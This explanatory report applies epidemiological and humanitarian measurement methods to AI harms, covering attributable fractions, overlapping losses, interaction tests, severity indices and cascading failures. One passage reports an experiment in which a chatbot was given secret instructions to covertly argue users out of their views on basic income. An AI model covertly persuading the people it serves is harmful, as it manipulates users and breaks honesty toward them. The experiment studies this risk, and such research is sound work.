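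Few policies would reduce exposure to zero. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general formula that replaces P in the numerator with P − P′, where P′ is the share of people still exposed under the alternative scenario. A law that halved chatbot use to 15% would prevent 3,000 of the 106,000 cases, or 2.8%. A safer chatbot that raised the risk by 10% instead of 20% would prevent the same number without reducing chatbot use.

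The 6,000 is also a net figure. Chatbots might have caused depression in 10,000 people and prevented it in 4,000 others. *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* therefore distinguishes the attributable fraction from the share of cases that an exposure actually caused, which researchers can estimate only under certain conditions.

Real data on AI and depression give a smaller number. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 US adults in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. About 10.3% used AI at least daily, and 32.0% of these had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, they found that daily users had 1.29 times the odds of everyone else. Odds ratios exaggerate the relative risk when a condition is common,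 and this one corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2. The attributable fraction is then about 2%, or between 1% and 3% allowing for statistical uncertainty in the odds ratio.

But AI is responsible for that 2% only if using it causes the symptoms. Perlis and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and they point out that their results fit equally well with depressed people turning to AI. This is plausible, because in another US survey, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. If the whole link comes from depressed people turning to AI, the attributable fraction is zero.

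Even when scientists agree on the cause, the size of the effect can remain very uncertain. Everyone accepts that fine-particle air pollution can kill, but a study of the Nordic countries cited by Plass and colleagues produced estimates from 1,800 to 18,000 deaths, depending on which published curve the researchers used to relate pollution to risk. Most calculations also combine this year's exposure with this year's illness, although some illnesses take years to develop. AI use has grown so fast that today's P would overstate the exposure that led to such illnesses.

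The formula also assumes that former users would have the same risk as people who never used the product. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that interpreting the fraction properly requires naming the intervention that would remove the exposure. If a government banned chatbots, some lonely users might call a friend, and others might drink more. A school programme that encouraged teenagers to spend less time with chatbots could have a different effect, even if it cut use by the same amount.

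### Why fractions for several causes don't add up

Suppose all four evictions in the invented agency's case happened only because the agency stopped a payment and the housing office refused rent support. If either office had acted correctly, all four households would have kept their homes. The attributable fraction is therefore 100% for the benefits agency and 100% for the housing office, a total of 200%. Each figure is the share of evictions that one office could have prevented, so the figures don't show how to divide the blame. That is a separate question, and it is fiercely disputed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

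The same thing happens on a much larger scale in the Global Burden of Disease Study, which measures burden in DALYs. It sorts risks into behavioural, metabolic, and environmental and occupational groups. Hay and colleagues report that, from largest to smallest, the groups accounted for 28.9%, 18.1% and 16.0% of the world's burden in 2023. These add up to 63%, but all the risks together accounted for only 45.6%. The extra 17.4 percentage points are double counting, because a heart attack that needed both smoking and high blood pressure, for example, counts in full under each group.

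The fractions of harm attributed to individual risks can add up to more than 100% without any mistake in the calculation. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* explains that the fraction for each risk is calculated as if that risk were removed and all the others stayed the same. For coronary heart disease in the European Union, Plass and colleagues found that the fractions for individual risks added up to 269%.

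If the risks act independently, researchers can combine their fractions by multiplying the shares that each would leave:

combined fraction = 1 − (1 − fraction A) × (1 − fraction B)

*Comparison of Methods Used to Estimate the Global Burden of Disease* gives an example about breastfeeding in which attributable fractions of 20% and 10% combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. This formula usually overestimates the total, because risks tend to occur in the same people. Plass and colleagues note that smoking and drinking occur together almost twice as often as they would by chance.

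Risks can also overlap through **mediation**, where one causes harm by way of another. For example, a salty diet damages the heart by raising blood pressure. The burden study corrects for this with a mediation factor, the share of one risk's effect that passes through the other. Suppose that poor sleep accounts for 20% of depression in a town and late-night chatbot use for 10%, but 60% of the chatbot's effect comes from lost sleep. Chatbot use then accounts for only 4% separately from sleep, and the two risks together account for 1 − 0.8 × 0.96, or about 23%, of depression.

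Some apparent overlap comes from using the wrong formula. In an example in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The paper attributes 16.7% of cases to the first exposure and 37.5% to the second, a total of 54.2%, but calculates the joint fraction as 44.5%. The totals differ because the formula for each exposure treats everyone else as unexposed. If there are 1,000 people and the risk without either exposure is 10%, there are 180 cases, of which the first exposure adds 20 and the second adds 60. These are 11.1% and 33.3% of all cases, which add up to the joint fraction, apart from rounding. An assessor comparing users of two rival chatbots could easily make the same error.

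Another solution is to attribute harm to combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which give each combination a share of the harm so that the shares total 100%. This method would assign all four evictions to the combination "stopped payment and refused rent support". That avoids double counting without treating either office as the sole cause of two evictions.

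### Exposure without using AI

All these calculations need an unexposed group, which may be hard to find for AI. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. **Personal exposure** is choosing to use AI directly, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. **Ambient exposure** comes from AI in the surroundings, such as an algorithm that ranks the news or sets the order in which a hospital sees its patients. They cite a survey in which 57% of US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% may still have had ambient exposure, for example through an algorithm that decided an insurance claim.

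Ignoring ambient exposure can make the attributable fraction much too small. Suppose the risk of depression would be 10% without AI, that ambient exposure raises it to 11% for everyone, and that personal use raises it to 13.2% for the 30% of people who use AI. A study comparing users with non-users would find an RR of 1.2 and an attributable fraction of 5.7%. The true fraction, measured against a world without AI, is 14.2%.

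Parikh and colleagues also describe four roles that AI can play in a study of health:

| Role | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Affects health directly | A teenager talks to a companion chatbot every day |
| Confounder | Affects both the supposed cause and the outcome | A feed algorithm influences how long people spend on social media and how they feel |
| Mediator | Passes on the effect of something else | Richer people can pay for better AI tools and so get better health information |
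| Effect modifier | Strengthens or weakens another effect | Decision support makes up for a doctor's inexperience |

Researchers need to adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure. Adjusting for drinking may have done this in the gambling research. Parikh and colleagues describe the mediator and modifier roles as hypotheses that still need direct evidence.

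Standard methods also rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI breaks both. One part is that a person's exposure does not affect anybody else's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this **interference**. For example, a recommendation algorithm learns from one person's clicks and changes what that person's friends see. In a simpler case, 180 households didn't apply to the benefits agency after hearing what had happened to others. If an assessor's comparison group were the households that the model never checked, it would include those 180, and the model would look safer than it was.

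The method also assumes that an exposure is the same for everyone who has it. Chatbots adapt to each user, so two people who use a chatbot daily may have very different experiences. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between how often students used AI and their symptoms of depression. But students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. A single relative risk for "AI use" would average these uses together, and might be close to 1 even if companionship were harmful.

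### Following users and comparing places

To study personal exposure, Parikh and colleagues outline a cohort study that would follow the same people over time. It would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. For 12 months, researchers would measure chatbot use by asking participants and recording app use on their phones. They would then look for new episodes of depression, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire for adolescents. The analysis would adjust for mental health at the start, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

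Starting with teenagers who have no diagnosis helps to establish whether chatbot use or illness came first, but some will already be unhappy without having seen a doctor. A bad month could also lead to more chatbot use the next month, which could then affect mood, so low mood can be both a confounder and an effect of earlier use. Ordinary adjustment for mood handles this badly. Parikh and colleagues suggest methods designed for exposures that vary over time, such as marginal structural models, which reweight the participants so that use in each month no longer depends on how they felt before.

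Weighting cannot solve the other difficulties they list. The chatbot may change halfway through the year, and the harm may come from what a teenager gives up, such as sport or sleep, rather than from the conversations. The study would also have to be large. If 5% of non-users and 6% of users became depressed in a year, researchers would need about 8,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Parikh and colleagues say that no cohort linking AI use to health outcomes exists yet.

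A cohort of individuals is less useful for studying ambient exposure, because everyone in a place may be equally exposed. Researchers can instead compare places, or periods before and after a sudden change, such as a new law or a change to a platform's safety filters. For example, applications to the benefits agency fell from 1,000 to 970 a month after its errors became known. If applications in a similar district without the model fell from 1,000 to 990 over the same period, a better job market probably explains ten of the missing 30. The estimate of applications lost because of the model is then 20 a month, or 120 households over six months instead of 180.

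This calculation assumes that the two districts would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that people in the second district hadn't heard about the errors. If they had, some of the ten stayed away because of the model too, and 120 is too low. An update to a popular chatbot can reach millions of people in every district on the same day, leaving nobody to compare them with. A company could prevent this by releasing the update in different places at different times, but outside researchers can't make it do so, and the company usually owns the data they would need.

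Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with pollution has limits. Pollution is rarely good for anyone, whereas AI may help people who use it a little and harm those who use it a lot. If so, a single relative risk would misrepresent both light and heavy users.

### Whether small exposures accumulate

Research on pollution also encourages the idea that many small doses add up to a large harm. This is a natural worry about chatbots, because a slight political slant could reach millions of people every day. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which people hold a single conversation. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments like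 these to studying diet by measuring one meal.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens over a longer period. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

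- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation.
- A control group of 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

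The treatment lasted eight weeks, and participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. In the final survey, the covert arguments had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation had moved it 21 points. The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on this question could be zero. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and the open effect was 0.36.

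One reason for the gap is that many people in the covert group never saw the arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Among people who received at least one argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

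The results give little sign of accumulation. Seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect and no upward trend. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. A typical covert argument was 54 words long, so the top third read roughly 100 words, nearly half of the 212 in a typical open conversation. If each word had been as persuasive as in an open conversation, their opinions should have moved by about 0.17 standard deviations.

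The effect may instead have faded between mentions. It was 0.099 among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. This is only weak evidence of fading, because the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random and compared the groups after seeing the main results.

The experiment was also limited to one issue, which the researchers chose partly because few people hold firm views on it. That should have made persuasion easier. On the other hand, the instructions were restrained, nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade, and participants knew that they might see persuasive material. A company willing to be less subtle might persuade users more, though they would probably notice, since even the restrained instructions made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and less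 worth recommending.

The researchers also cancelled a planned four-week follow-up survey, so it is unclear how long either effect lasts. The comparison favours the open conversation, because they measured its effect minutes after it ended. In an earlier test on the same platform, the effect of a chatbot that praised social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 over three weeks. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded at that rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect.

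This experiment shows how badly an estimate can go wrong when it multiplies a laboratory effect by the number of users. For a chatbot with 10 million users, the 21-point effect would imply 2.1 million changed votes. The covert result implies 100,000, with a range from 370,000 in the intended direction to 160,000 in the other. Even a small effect could matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues point out. One experiment on opinions also cannot rule out that loneliness, lost skills or dependence on a chatbot build up.

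## Adding up harms that fall on the same people

Of the 100 households whose payments the invented benefits agency wrongly stopped, 40 also lost their rent support. Even with a severity weight for each loss, an assessor has to decide how bad it is to suffer both at once.

### Four ways to combine two weights

Suppose that a stopped payment has a weight of 0.3 and a refusal of rent support has a weight of 0.2. Four rules give four answers for a household that lives with both:

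| Rule | Calculation | Combined weight | Weighted years if 40 households live with both for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.3 + 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Multiplicative | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) | 0.44 | 17.6 |
| Maximum | The larger of 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Interaction | Measured directly, for example 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 |

Adding harms together treats each loss as equally bad whether or not it comes alone. This goes wrong for people with many problems, because their disability weights can add up to more than 1. *Disability weights for comorbidity and their influence on Health-adjusted Life Expectancy* (van Baal, Hoeymans and colleagues, 2006) points out that a person would then lose more than a year of health in one year.

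The multiplicative rule avoids this by applying each weight to whatever is left. The stopped payment leaves the household with 0.7, and the refusal takes a fifth of that, so it adds 0.14 instead of 0.2. The maximum rule counts only the worse loss. If the combined loss is above 0.5, the two losses interact and make each other worse, perhaps because the household could have covered either one from savings but not both.

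The Global Burden of Disease Study has used the multiplicative rule. Van Baal and colleagues cite earlier research that gives it some support, because each further chronic condition added less disability than the one before. The same research found that having two diseases was often no more disabling than having one of them, which fits the maximum rule better. But these findings concern chronic illness, and a family's second loss of income may add harm differently. Van Baal and colleagues suggest learning from surveys in which people rate their overall health, since respondents then decide how their problems combine.

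### How much the rule matters

Hilderink, Plasmans and colleagues (2016), in *Accounting for multimorbidity can affect the estimation of the Burden of Disease*, compared the first three rules for 25 conditions in the Netherlands, from asthma to dementia. They also had to estimate how many people had each combination of conditions. In the simplest version, they assumed that conditions coincide only by chance, so if 5% of people have diabetes and 4% have heart disease, 0.2% have both. In the fullest version, they did this calculation separately for men and women in each five-year age group and assumed that any two conditions occur together about 1.3 times as often as chance would predict.

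The totals below are in millions of years lived with disability. The two marked "about" follow from the percentages that Hilderink and colleagues report:

| Rule | Overlap by chance | Overlap by age, sex and linked conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Multiplicative | 1.64 | about 1.55 |
| Maximum | about 1.48 | 1.28 |

Adding gives the same total however the conditions overlap, but the other two rules give a lower total when more conditions fall on the same people. The drop from 1.72 to 1.28 million is therefore due partly to the rule and partly to illnesses clustering in old age. The estimate for heart failure, which mostly affects older people, fell by up to 43%, while the estimate for anxiety disorders fell by at most 13%.

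None of this is evidence against compounding. Hilderink and colleagues assumed that combinations worse than the sum of their parts matter little across a whole population, and left them out, so their correction could only lower the total. McDonald, Haagsma and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for comorbidity in incidence-based DALY calculations*, acknowledge that adding and multiplying may both understate how bad a combination is.

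An awkward consequence of the downward correction is that a city could reduce its measured harm by concentrating its mistakes on the same households. Suppose a city's offices wrongly stop 100 payments and wrongly refuse rent support 100 times, and each loss lasts a year. If these losses fall on 200 different households, the burden is 50 weighted years under every rule. If they all fall on the same 100 households, it is 44 under the multiplicative rule and 30 under the maximum rule.

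The rules can also distort decisions about whom to help first. Restoring rent support saves 0.2 for a household that has lost nothing else, but only 0.14 for one whose payments have also stopped. Van Baal and colleagues noticed the same problem in medicine, where both rules give less priority to treating people with several diseases. An assessor can make this visible by publishing the total alongside the number of people with two or more losses.

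### Losses that start and end at different times

Two weights need combining only while both losses last. If a household's payment stops for three months, and it is refused rent support for ten months starting in the third, the losses overlap for one month. Adding the weights gives 2.9 weighted months and the multiplicative rule gives 2.84, so the choice of rule hardly matters here.

With many people and several losses, simulating each person's history is easier. McDonald and colleagues did this for 1,000 imaginary patients with colorectal cancer, some of whom caught pneumonia in hospital. The model moves forward one day at a time, and random draws determine whether a patient's illness reaches its next stage. For example, 39% of those with pneumonia develop severe sepsis over about nine days, so the model gives each of them a 5.3% chance per day. The model then applies the multiplicative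 rule to whatever conditions each patient has that day.

The total came to 545 years lived with disability, compared with 549 when the researchers added the weights. The difference was small partly because only about one patient in eight caught pneumonia. For severe sepsis alone, adding overstated the burden by about 25%. An assessor could simulate benefit claimants in the same way, but would need the start and end dates of each loss.

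### When one loss makes another more likely

Burden researchers usually reduce the total when harms overlap, while people who write about compounding harm expect the total to exceed the sum of the separate harms. Both can be right. For example, being refused rent support may add less misery for a household that has already lost its payment, but that household may also be far more likely to be refused.

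Take 1,000 households that claim both kinds of support, and suppose that the agency wrongly stops payments to 100 of them. The housing office then wrongly refuses 40% of those 100, because it relies on the agency's records, but only 5% of the other 900. If each loss lasts a year, the multiplicative rule gives:

| Losses | Households | Weight | Weighted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped payment only | 60 | 0.3 | 18 |
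| Both | 40 | 0.44 | 17.6 |
| Refused rent support only | 45 | 0.2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **145** | | **44.6** |

Adding up all 100 stopped payments and all 85 refusals without correcting for overlap would give 47 weighted years, 2.4 more than the corrected total. If the stopped payments had not affected the housing office's decisions, it would have refused five of the 100 households instead of 40, and the corrected total would have been 39.7. The copied records therefore added 4.9 weighted years.

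We can use the same figures to calculate how much a stopped payment harms a household. The household loses 0.3 and has a 40% chance of losing another 0.14, so its average loss is 0.356. Without the stopped payment, it would have had a 5% chance of losing 0.2, an average loss of 0.01. The stopped payment therefore adds 0.346 to the household's average loss, which is more than its own weight of 0.3.

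With these weights, the harm exceeds 0.3 only if the risk of refusal rises by a factor of more than 0.2 ÷ 0.14, or about 1.43. In the example, it rises eightfold. Under the maximum rule, no increase would be enough, because the refusal adds nothing once the payment has stopped.

This calculation assumes that the stopped payment causes the extra refusals. Hilderink and colleagues mention that illnesses can occur together because one leads to another, as diabetes can lead to heart disease, or because both have the same cause, as smoking causes strokes and lung disease. Only the first case is compounding. Irregular work might instead cause both offices' software to make mistakes about the same households, even if the offices never exchanged a record. Correcting the agency's mistakes would then not prevent the refusals.

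### Testing for interaction

Two losses may also cause more of some third harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Epidemiologists test for this by comparing four groups. Suppose that researchers follow 4,000 households for a year, 1,000 in each group, and record who loses their home:

| Group | Lose their home | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 1% | 1 |
| Stopped payment only | 3% | 3 |
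| Refused rent support only | 2% | 2 |
| Both | 10% | 10 |

The stopped payment alone adds two percentage points to the risk and the refusal alone adds one. If their effects simply added up, 4% of households with both losses would lose their homes. The real figure is 10%, so the combination accounts for six extra points. The usual measure expresses this excess as a multiple of the risk in the group with neither loss:

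relative excess risk due to interaction = RR(both) − RR(payment only) − RR(refusal only) + 1

Here the value is 10 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 6. A value of zero means no interaction, and a negative value means the losses together do less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Some researchers instead check whether the relative risks multiply, and the two tests can give different results. If 5% of the households with both losses lost their homes, that would be more than the 4% expected from adding but less than the 6% expected from multiplying (3 × 2). Adding is the right comparison for an assessor who wants to know how many evictions the combination causes, because the result is a number of households.

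The test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 households in each group, the 95% interval for the six extra points runs from about 3.6 to 8.4. With 40 in each group, it would run from roughly −6 to 18, which is compatible with a large interaction or none. The agency has only 40 households with both losses, so its own records could not show whether the two losses interact.

Similar problems have affected research on **syndemics**, which are diseases that cluster under harmful social conditions and worsen one another. The anthropologist Merrill Singer coined the word in the 1990s and used it to describe drug abuse, violence and AIDS in poor American neighbourhoods. Tsai and Burns (2015), in *Syndemics of psychosocial problems and HIV risk*, reviewed attempts to test the idea and found that most researchers had counted each person's problems and looked at whether risk rose with the count.

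That approach cannot show an interaction. If the four groups above had risks of 1%, 3%, 2% and 4%, risk would rise with the number of losses, but the relative excess risk would be zero.

Defenders of the idea reply that other evidence is relevant besides survey statistics. For example, laboratory and clinical research shows that HIV weakens the body's defences against tuberculosis, and fieldwork can show how violence or poverty keeps people from treatment. This is a fair point about particular pairs of diseases, but it does not show that every group of problems found together is a syndemic.

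Tsai and other researchers have since pointed out that one epidemic may lead to another without the two doing more harm together than they would separately. The copied benefit records worked like this. They raised the burden even though the combined weight of the losses was less than the sum of their separate weights. An assessor who finds no interaction should still check whether one loss makes the other more likely.

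### How aid agencies judge overlapping needs

Aid agencies face overlapping losses in every war or flood, and they rarely have time to follow thousands of households for a year. UN agencies, charities and donors have developed a shared method, the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF). The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum that coordinates humanitarian aid, endorsed its *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023), which introduced the current version. Global Protection Cluster's *JIAF 2.0* (2023), a training presentation, shows how analysts separately estimate how many people need help and how severe conditions are where needs overlap.

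To estimate how many people are in need in each small area, analysts take the highest figure that the partners have validated for any sector of aid, such as food, health or shelter. If 10,000 people need food, 6,000 need clean water and 4,000 need shelter, the estimate is 10,000.

This applies the maximum rule to people instead of weights. It avoids counting anyone twice, but it assumes that everyone who needs water or shelter also needs food. If nobody had more than one need, the correct figure would be 20,000. The method therefore flags suspicious figures for discussion, for example when the two highest sectors differ by more than 30%.

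To estimate severity, each sector first grades the area from phase 1 (minor or no problems) to phase 5 (collapse). A rule then converts these grades into a preliminary level for the area:

| Level | Overlap between sectors | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Fewer than four in phase 2 or worse | Under 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | At least four in phase 2 or worse | Under 0.5 |
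| 3. Severe | At least four in phase 3 or worse | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| 4. Extreme | At least four in phase 4 or worse | 1 to 1.99 |
| 5. Catastrophic | At least two in phase 5 and two others in phase 4 or worse | 2 or more |

(One slide in the presentation requires four others, instead of two, for level 5.)

Up to level 4, the rule amounts to using the grade of the fourth-worst sector. This can give strange results, such as rating an area "minimal" when food, water and health care are all in phase 4 but nothing else is wrong.

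Analysts therefore compare the preliminary level with evidence on deaths, malnutrition, epidemics, how families are coping and human rights violations. If 1.5 people in every 10,000 were dying each day in that area, the death rate would point to level 4. The partners would then review all the evidence and try to agree on a final level, rather than calculate it with a formula. There are rules for what to do if they cannot agree.

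Numbers and severity have since become less separate. According to Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*, the framework now covers only areas at level 3 or higher. The overview attributes a fall in one country's estimate of people in need mainly to this tighter rule. A reader who saw only the two totals might think conditions there had improved.

ICVA's *Collective Humanitarian Planning NGO Position Paper* (2025), from a network of aid organisations, also reports that charities and donors struggle to trust the final numbers because analysts do not apply the method consistently or openly. It adds that the planning process does not make proper use of what communities say about their own needs.

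The overlap rule has a further problem for anyone measuring harms to the same people, because it compares sectors within an area rather than within a household. A district could reach level 4 even if families in the north lacked food while different families in the south lacked water, health care and shelter. JIAF guidance describes the results as showing where needs compound one another, but the grades alone cannot show that those needs fall on the same households.

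### An index that grades its own data

Donors also have to compare one crisis with another. Many use the INFORM Severity Index, which the European Commission's research centre and the analysis group ACAPS update every month. Poljanšek, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *INFORM Severity Index*, describe the latest version of the method. Scores run from 0 to 5, though they propose changing this to 0 to 10. The index has three dimensions:

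- **Impact:** how large an area and how many people the crisis affects, including deaths and displacement.
- **Conditions:** how many people are in need and how bad their situation is.
- **Complexity:** how far insecurity, weak institutions or blocked roads hinder aid.

Impact and conditions together make up 70% of the score, and complexity makes up 30%. Within the 70%, conditions count twice as much as impact, and a geometric mean combines the two:

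severity = 0.7 × (impact^(1/3) × conditions^(2/3)) + 0.3 × complexity

A crisis with scores of 2 for impact, 4 for conditions and 3 for complexity gets 0.7 × 3.17 + 0.3 × 3, or about 3.1.

Poljanšek and colleagues want a crisis to score zero if either impact or conditions is zero, and an ordinary geometric mean makes the 70% part zero in that case. But they also describe reversing the scores before taking the mean and then reversing the result, which gives high scores more influence. That version gives about 3.3 for the same crisis and does not fall to zero when impact does, so the two properties cannot come from the same formula.

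They tested how much such choices matter by recalculating the index 4,000 times with different formulas and with weights up to 20% higher or lower. Only 4 of 154 crises moved to a different severity level. Changes in the formula accounted for 87% of the variation in scores, far more than these changes in the weights.

One part of the conditions score measures how concentrated the suffering is. Analysts start with the people at level 5, the worst level, and add each lower level in turn until they have included at least 5% of the population. The last level added is the score for this part. In an example with 100 people, four are at level 5 and two are at level 4. Level 5 covers only 4% of the population, so analysts add level 4, which brings the total to 6% and makes the score 4.

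A cut-off like this can hide severe need. If 4.9% of people are at level 3 and everyone else is at level 1, the score is 1. Poljanšek and colleagues propose taking the average level of the worst-off 5% instead, which gives 2.96. In the example with 100 people, it gives (4 × 5 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5, or 4.8.

The score also depends on where analysts draw the boundary. If they widened the area to include another 100 people, all at level 1, the score would fall from 4 to 3 under the present rule and from 4.8 to 4.0 under the proposed one, even though nobody's situation had changed.

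The index has a separate reliability score, also from 0 to 5, on which a higher number means worse data. It averages three scores, for source quality, data age and missing information. The age score is 5 × days ÷ 365, capped at 5, so data that are 146 days old score 2. The missing information score is 5 if three or more of the index's components cannot be calculated.

Poljanšek and colleagues found a serious fault in the age score. The system counts age from the day someone entered the data, so entering an old survey again makes it look new. If the other two scores are both 2, year-old data should give a reliability score of 3, but re-entering them today would reduce it to about 1.3, which the index describes as highly reliable. They recommend counting from the date of collection or publication.

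### What AI evaluators could take over

AI evaluators could borrow the practice of reporting numbers, severity and reliability separately. In the 1,000-household example, the agency would report that 145 households had at least one loss and that 40 of those had both losses. It would then describe conditions among the 40 and say how old and complete its records were. A single score would hide the difference between many households with one loss and a few with several.

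The proposed average for the worst-off 5% would also be useful for AI systems whose errors pile up on a few people. An evaluator could also borrow JIAF's review stage, so that a claimants' group can challenge a preliminary level that does not match its members' experience.

The grading is harder to transfer. Aid agencies have spent years agreeing what phase 3 means for food and for shelter, and can check their grades against death rates. AI evaluators have no comparable scale for matching a level of lost privacy to a level of lost income. Most also lack records that link the same person across several systems, and nobody can count the 40 households without them.

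Aid agencies sometimes work in places with neither household surveys nor local assessments. The Global Protection Cluster's *Protection Severity & PiN Data Poor Scenario Tool for the 2027 HPC* (2026) offers a fallback for these places, but it still requires population figures and an earlier assessment of risks, and its results are only indicative.

Incident databases contain some information on overlap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the number of reported incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024. But this count doesn't measure exposure, and one incident can harm one person financially and another physically. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which covers incidents involving children, found that harm to a child's dignity or identity most often appeared together with toxic portrayals of whole groups. A single sexual deepfake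 could receive both labels even if no child suffered two separate harms.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) uses the Jaccard index to examine which groups of people appear together in the AI Incident Database. The index divides the number of incidents that harm both groups by the number that harm at least one of them. If 100 incidents harm children, 200 harm women, and 50 of these harm both, the index is 50 ÷ 250, or 0.2.

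### People harmed through several identities at once

People can also face overlapping harms because of who they are. Legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's concept of intersectionality describes how Black women, for example, can face discrimination that neither Black men nor white women face. An AI system could therefore pass separate tests for race and gender bias and still discriminate against Black women.

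*Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) looked for such harms in 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model applied a fixed set of rules to identify 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities, with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender, although risk assessments that consider combinations of identities focus almost entirely on race and gender. Bogucka and colleagues found harm "amplified up to three times" for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

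This is good evidence that assessments should look beyond race and gender, but it does not show that these groups face three times the risk. Suppose that 20% of the harmed people in an archive are adolescents and 25% are women or girls. If the two were unrelated, 5% would be adolescent girls, so a share of 15% would be three times as high as expected. The share might be higher because people use AI to target girls, because girls use certain apps more, or because journalists report their cases more often. The presence of political elites on the list suggests that news coverage has at least some influence on which groups appear there. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many people in each group were exposed but not harmed.

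Press coverage does not influence the results of an experiment. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how language models explain science and mathematics to students with different profiles in India and the United States. The explanations differed more between students as the researchers combined disadvantages such as low income, disability, caste or race, and a less prestigious college. These gaps were larger than the separate effects would predict, which shows an interaction in the models' output. How much it harms students depends on what they go on to learn.

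*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible. Ten characteristics with only two values each produce 1,024 groups. The 1,513 harmed subjects in the incident study would average about one and a half per group, too few to compare. The paper also warns that members of one group can experience the same output differently, and that the most dominant members may define what counts as harm.

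An assessor can manage this by choosing a few combinations in advance. The benefits agency might choose disabled single parents who claim both kinds of support, recruit enough of them to detect a difference, and interview several individually instead of relying on one representative.

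## Modelling how failures spread between systems

The housing office refused 40 households because it relied on the benefits agency's wrong records. An assessor can describe a cascade like this afterwards by tracing effects from one office to the next. But the assessor needs a model to estimate how far the next failure might spread, or how many offices might fail on the same day. The simplest model requires only an error rate, while the most demanding requires a map of which systems depend on which.

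### A chain of steps

Suppose an AI agent needs 100 steps to process a claim, and each step has a 1% chance of going wrong. The chance that all 100 go right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The agent therefore makes at least one error in 63% of claims:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

A test that scored each step separately would give this agent 99%. To cut the share of faulty claims to 5%, its developer would have to reduce the error rate to about one step in 2,000.

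The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, but real errors often cluster in difficult cases. If half of the claims are simple and never go wrong, and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate per step is still 1%, but only 43% of claims contain an error. The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If a check after each step corrects 90% of errors, the share of faulty claims falls from 63% to about 10%.

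### Failures with a shared cause

**Common-mode failure** is the simultaneous failure of several systems because they share a component, a supplier or data. Take ten hospitals that each have a 5% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 a year, whether or not the hospitals use the same model. The difference is in how the failures fall:

| | Independent failures | Shared model is the only cause |
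|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Sharing a model makes it less likely that anything goes wrong in a given year, but when something does, all ten hospitals can fail together. If one hospital fails, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if all ten fail, there may be nowhere to send them. The harm from ten simultaneous failures could therefore be far more than ten times the harm from one.

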